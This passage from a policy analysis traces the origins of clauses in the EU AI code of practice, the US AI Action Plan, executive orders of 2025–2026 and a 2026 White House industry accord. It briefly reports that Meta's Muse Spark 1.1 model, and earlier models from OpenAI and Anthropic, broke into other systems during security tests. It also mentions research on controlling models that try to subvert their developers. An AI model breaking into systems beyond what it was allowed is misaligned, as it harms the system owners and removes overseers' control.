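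The later drafts are evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, that providers controlled the process. If they had, the rules on outside testing would probably not have become stricter after providers had won a weaker version. However, the chairs dropped the second draft's numerical targets, such as a requirement that 80% of the most important tests be state of the art. The British trade association techUK (2025) described this as a major change in the third draft. The chairs said they had made the reporting duties more precise in exchange.

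| Measure or change | Likely source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and duty to stop | METR's 2023 proposal, through company policies and the Seoul commitments | Proposed by a safety group and written by others |
| Compulsory list of four risks | The AI Act's recitals | Begun elsewhere |
| Discrimination taken off that list | None documented | Undetermined |
| Outside testing before release | The AI Act's recitals and company promises | Begun elsewhere |
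| Return to a stricter testing rule | Possibly Anderljung or participants who wanted compulsory tests | Undetermined |
| Protection for independent researchers | Academics | Begun elsewhere |
| Deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days | Article 73 of the AI Act | Begun elsewhere |
| Five-day deadline for breaches and stolen weights | None documented | Undetermined |
| Whistleblower protection | The EU directive of 2019 | Begun elsewhere |
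| Whistleblower commitment reduced to examples | None documented | Undetermined |
| Model reports | The AI Act and companies' model cards | Begun elsewhere |
| Limits on publishing the reports | AI companies | Begun elsewhere |

### What the unpublished comments could settle

The chairs received more than 1,100 written submissions in the first three rounds. The form for the first draft, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked participants for their opinion of each measure. The answers could therefore show what The Future Society, SaferAI (which Campos founded), METR, the companies and the rights groups each wanted on each one. California's committee analyses are rarely that detailed.

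Without the answers, researchers cannot tell whether safety groups asked for the five-day deadline, or whether they supported, opposed or ignored the removal of discrimination. Participants were free to publish their own comments, but researchers would still need to see the rest to find out whether 50 organisations had made the same request.

The Commission could release the submissions, or at least the ratings by type of organisation. Researchers could request them under the EU's access rules, though companies might object. Notes from the provider workshops would be even more useful, because they might show who first proposed the exceptions to outside testing and whether any company made its signature depend on the whistleblower clause.

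## The Trump administration's executive actions, 2025 and 2026

Safety groups had fewer allies in the Trump administration than in the governments of California, New York and the European Union. The administration revoked Executive Order 14110 on its first day and later set out to overturn state AI laws. Even so, parts of its own AI policy resemble what safety groups had asked for. But security agencies, AI companies and members of Congress wanted some of the same things, and from the spring of 2026 officials were also reacting to AI models that had become much better at hacking.

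### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. It published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan lists about 90 tasks for federal agencies, most of them meant to speed up AI development, and places no duties on companies.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) tailored its response to a Republican administration, but most of its requests failed. It described its proposals as a way of "protecting the presidency from loss of control" and listed as a contact a former adviser to Senator John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

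| What the institute asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Mandatory off-switches | Nothing similar |
| A bar on developing uncontrollable AI | Research on controlling AI, but no limits on development |
| A ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion | Nothing similar |
| Strong antitrust enforcement | A review of past Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI companies |
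| Export controls on advanced models | Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| AI free from ideological agendas | A rule that federal agencies buy only "objective" language models |
| Tracking of job losses | Federal research on how AI affects the labour market |

The last two rows are matches, but neither is good evidence of influence. Trump had already called for AI free from "ideological bias" in a January 2025 order, so the institute was probably repeating his words. Anthropic had also asked the government to collect better data on AI's economic effects.

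The plan's passage on interpretability looks more like a safety group's work. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, which even developers understand poorly. The plan assigned DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a general AI policy advocacy group, put this research "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its importance, since it is one of 90 items.

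DARPA had started a programme on explainable AI in 2017 and another on protecting models from deception in 2019, so nobody needed to suggest interpretability or robustness to it, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a much-discussed essay on interpretability in April 2025. "Control" is more likely to have come from safety advocates. Redwood Research, a safety group, had used the term "AI control" in a December 2023 paper for methods that keep a model safe even if it is trying to subvert its developers. But "control" is also an ordinary engineering word, and the plan justified the research partly on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The record supports only a resemblance, and the origin is undetermined.

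The plan's main testing body was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The plan assigned it to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had asked for the institute to survive, and in October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits had asked Congress to make it permanent. With so many supporters, its survival can't be credited to any one of them. The clause counts as "begun elsewhere", with the Biden administration as the source.

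### DNA screening returns

Under the plan, any institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. The government would enforce the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.

Biosecurity groups had asked for such a clause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Public Comment Response to RFI* urged the government to promote "robust nucleic acid synthesis screening". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the clause as one of the centre's main recommendations. But the guide points out that the funding condition and the enforcement mechanism mirror an order that Trump signed in May 2025, and that the May order had renewed the funding condition from Executive Order 14110. The centre's account is probably reliable, because these details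 weaken its own claim to credit.

The clause therefore began in Biden's order and older biosecurity practice. The comments may have helped preserve it, but Trump's May order shows that the policy already had support inside the White House.

### What Dean Ball brought with him

Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, joined the White House in April 2025, after the comment period had closed, and left in August. He had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 and was not an ally of the safety groups on legislation. But in October 2024 he had written an article for TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a safety group. They proposed that frontier developers disclose what their models could do, publish their arguments for why the models were safe, and protect whistleblowers.

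The Action Plan includes none of those duties, although Ball knew the safety advocates' ideas and had publicly endorsed some, including these. His superiors may have objected, or he may have thought such duties needed a statute. Either way, his link to Kokotajlo is weak evidence that safety groups shaped the text.

### The order against state AI laws

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. After the Senate rejected the first attempt in July, they launched a second on 20 November, when they tried to attach a provision to the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order. It had four main parts:

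- The Attorney General would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered most burdensome.
- States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
- Two of Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, would draft a federal law to override state ones.

The order's exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law. Sacks and Kratsios could not propose to override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or states' own purchases and use of AI. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing a state over any of those subjects.

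Most of this can be traced to Congress. Senator Ted Cruz had tied the first proposed moratorium to the same broadband programme in June 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated an exemption for children's online safety before turning against the whole moratorium. The data centre exemption has no documented author, though opposition to data centres was already bipartisan.

The order contains no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, which would have been a clear sign of safety groups' influence, since several of them had campaigned against both moratoriums. Safety groups may have prompted one smaller change. A draft that leaked in November contained a passage attacking SB 53 as the product of speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order omits this passage and instead criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Nobody has said publicly who removed the passage, and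 companies had as much reason as safety groups to want it removed, since Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI had spoken well of it.

The proposal for a federal law followed in 2026. It would preempt state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The June 2026 order

By May 2026, the administration was considering its own oversight of AI. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's commentary round-up *AI*, said the White House had "pulled a 180". That month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

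Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. He then signed a slightly different version, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create two things. The first was a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

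- ask the government whether a model they were developing would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The 30 days come before the first release to partners, not before the public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

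The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found that this text cut the government's early access from 90 days in the May draft to 30, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Some people in industry had wanted only 14 days. Sacks, who had reportedly persuaded Trump to delay the order, told journalists that the shorter period was a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The cut to 30 days counts as "begun elsewhere", with industry and Sacks as the source.

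Sacks also claimed credit for the language against licensing. Neil Chilson, a technology policy commentator, noted that the earlier leaked draft had also ruled out licensing. Sacks may still deserve credit for that language, but he cannot have won it by delaying the order.

### Who wanted the government to test models?

Dean Ball, by then outside the government, called the June order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin". *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and largely agrees. Ball disliked the order, so he was not praising his own side. But the contingent he described consisted of officials, who can worry about AI without being persuaded by a safety group.

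The order's scope, which is limited to hacking, is better evidence than Ball's remark. Safety groups' proposals usually also cover biological weapons and loss of control, as do SB 53, the EU code and Biden's order. A safety group that had helped write the text would probably have asked for at least one of them. It would also have been odd for such a group to choose the NSA, an intelligence agency, over CAISI. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supported the order, wanted CAISI in charge because a civilian body would be more transparent.

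Not all safety advocates wanted the order, either. In late May, when it appeared to have been abandoned, Kokotajlo agreed with Ball that the draft's testing regime was probably worse than nothing.

The text matches the interests of security agencies much better. It gives the NSA the final decision on which models qualify, and much of the rest concerns the defence of federal networks. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, probably made the order urgent. Sacks said that the order was meant for leaps in hacking ability and gave Mythos as his example. The clause on trusted partners also resembles Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had already been giving selected organisations access to Mythos, with the government vetoing some additions. The order may simply have formalised an arrangement that officials and Anthropic had improvised that spring.

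Neither OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* nor *The Great American AI Act* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026), a draft bill by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, can be the source, because both were published too late. OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week as the order, and the draft bill has a time stamp from the morning of the signing. Trump had nearly signed a text 12 days earlier that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called "nearly identical". Trahan or OpenAI might still have shared their ideas privately before then.

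Early government access to models predates all of these. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let Biden's AI Safety Institute test major models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made a similar point about the June order, saying the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. METR's test of GPT-4 is an older precedent from a safety group, but it has no documented link to the 2026 order, and the 2024 agreements match the order much more closely.

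### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, and that smaller developers complained. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates urged Trump to release the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to share information about it.

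The order required officials to classify only the process for measuring hacking ability, not the voluntary framework. Ball guessed that the secrecy around the measurements hid an embarrassment, which was that officials would fail to agree on anything better than the old threshold of 10^26 operations. If Ball was right, Trump's policy would have kept a number that Trump himself had revoked and that probably came from RAND in 2023.

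Because the framework's text is not public, nobody outside the process can compare its definitions, tests or deadlines with anyone's proposal, so every clause counts as undetermined. The September letter is weak evidence that its signatories had not written the framework, because people who help with a confidential text can also want it published.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the system is. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described the system in October 2026 as de facto licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The clause against licensing did not prevent either action, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section of the order.

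### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long and has no penalties. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord's authorship is unusually well documented. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) reported that the idea came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stan (2026) adds in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg had been sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the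 executives met Trump. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but no rival account has appeared.

Zuckerberg had a motive besides safety, since a voluntary pledge might have made an AI regulator seem less necessary. Earlier that month, the administration was weighing two models for a regulator, both run by industry, and he had reportedly telephoned Trump about one proposal, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

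Reuters quoted two of the accord's terms in a story that The Straits Times published as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies would work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems worked as the designers intended, and would try to ensure that their AI did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Zuckerberg made the promise about hacking shortly after Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Meta was the third large developer to disclose such a breach, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety groups had warned for years that models might act against their developers' wishes, but the incidents alone are enough to explain the clause.

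### Where the outside audits came from

Several others had proposed outside audits before Zuckerberg did. The Future of Life Institute asked California for them in 2024. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI, published a detailed scheme in January 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists third-party audits among the requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint. Trahan called for them around the same time and wanted accredited private organisations to work inside the companies.

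Illinois had gone furthest. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires audits from January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AVERI endorsed the bill, but that does not show that it proposed the audit clause. Large developers that signed the accord were promising, in looser terms, what Illinois would soon require of them.

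All these proposals were public before September, so dates cannot separate them, but comparing what auditors would check is more revealing. In Illinois, auditors will check compliance. AVERI defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep access to information that companies keep private. Under the accord, auditors would instead check whether a system works as its designers intended. A system could pass that test and still be dangerous if its designers had intended something reckless.

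The accord's structure resembles the rules for company accounts more closely than it resembles any safety group's proposal. Zuckerberg said that the companies would build "robust internal controls" and that their boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, large American public companies have had to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, have an outside auditor check them, and maintain an independent audit committee on the board. The chief executive of a public company would know these rules well, but nobody has said that Zuckerberg copied them, so this too is only a resemblance.

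The audit commitment therefore counts as "begun elsewhere", with Meta as the source. The idea was already popular, and no documented chain of texts links the commitment to safety groups' proposals, as one does for some of the clauses in California and New York. Safety groups had helped to create the public anxiety that may have pushed the companies to sign something, but that would have affected whether the accord existed, not how it was worded.

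### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. In early December, an administration task force and the six companies agreed on some. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

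The audits themselves have no deadline. A company could meet its first obligation by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028 or never reports publicly. The internal teams will also be a small change for some signatories. OpenAI, for example, has had a team working on catastrophic risks since 2023.

The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company audits. That may explain the board committees, but the published accounts do not show whether he or the companies suggested them.

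| Text and clause | Likely source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Action Plan:** research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, Anthropic and safety researchers are all possible | Undetermined |
| **Action Plan:** CAISI's tests of frontier models | Biden's AI Safety Institute | Begun elsewhere |
| **Action Plan:** DNA screening | Biden's order and biosecurity groups, through Trump's order of May 2025 | Begun elsewhere |
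| **December 2025 order:** loss of broadband money | Senator Cruz's moratorium | Begun elsewhere |
| **December 2025 order:** child safety exemption | Probably Senator Blackburn's compromise | Begun elsewhere |
| **December 2025 order:** data centre exemption | None documented | Undetermined |
| **December 2025 order:** criticism of SB 53 removed | None documented | Undetermined |
| **June 2026 order:** government access before release | Agreements of 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic | Begun elsewhere |
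| **June 2026 order:** classified tests of hacking ability | Probably security agencies, in response to Mythos | Begun elsewhere |
| **June 2026 order:** access cut from 90 days to 30 | Industry and Sacks | Begun elsewhere |
| **June 2026 order:** no mandatory licensing | Probably Sacks | Begun elsewhere |
| **Testing framework:** all clauses | Text not public | Undetermined |
| **Accord:** outside auditors and board review | Meta, possibly following the rules for company accounts | Begun elsewhere |
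| **Accord:** no unintended hacking | Meta, after the incidents of 2026 | Begun elsewhere |
| **Accord:** deadlines for teams and auditors | The task force and the six companies | Begun elsewhere |
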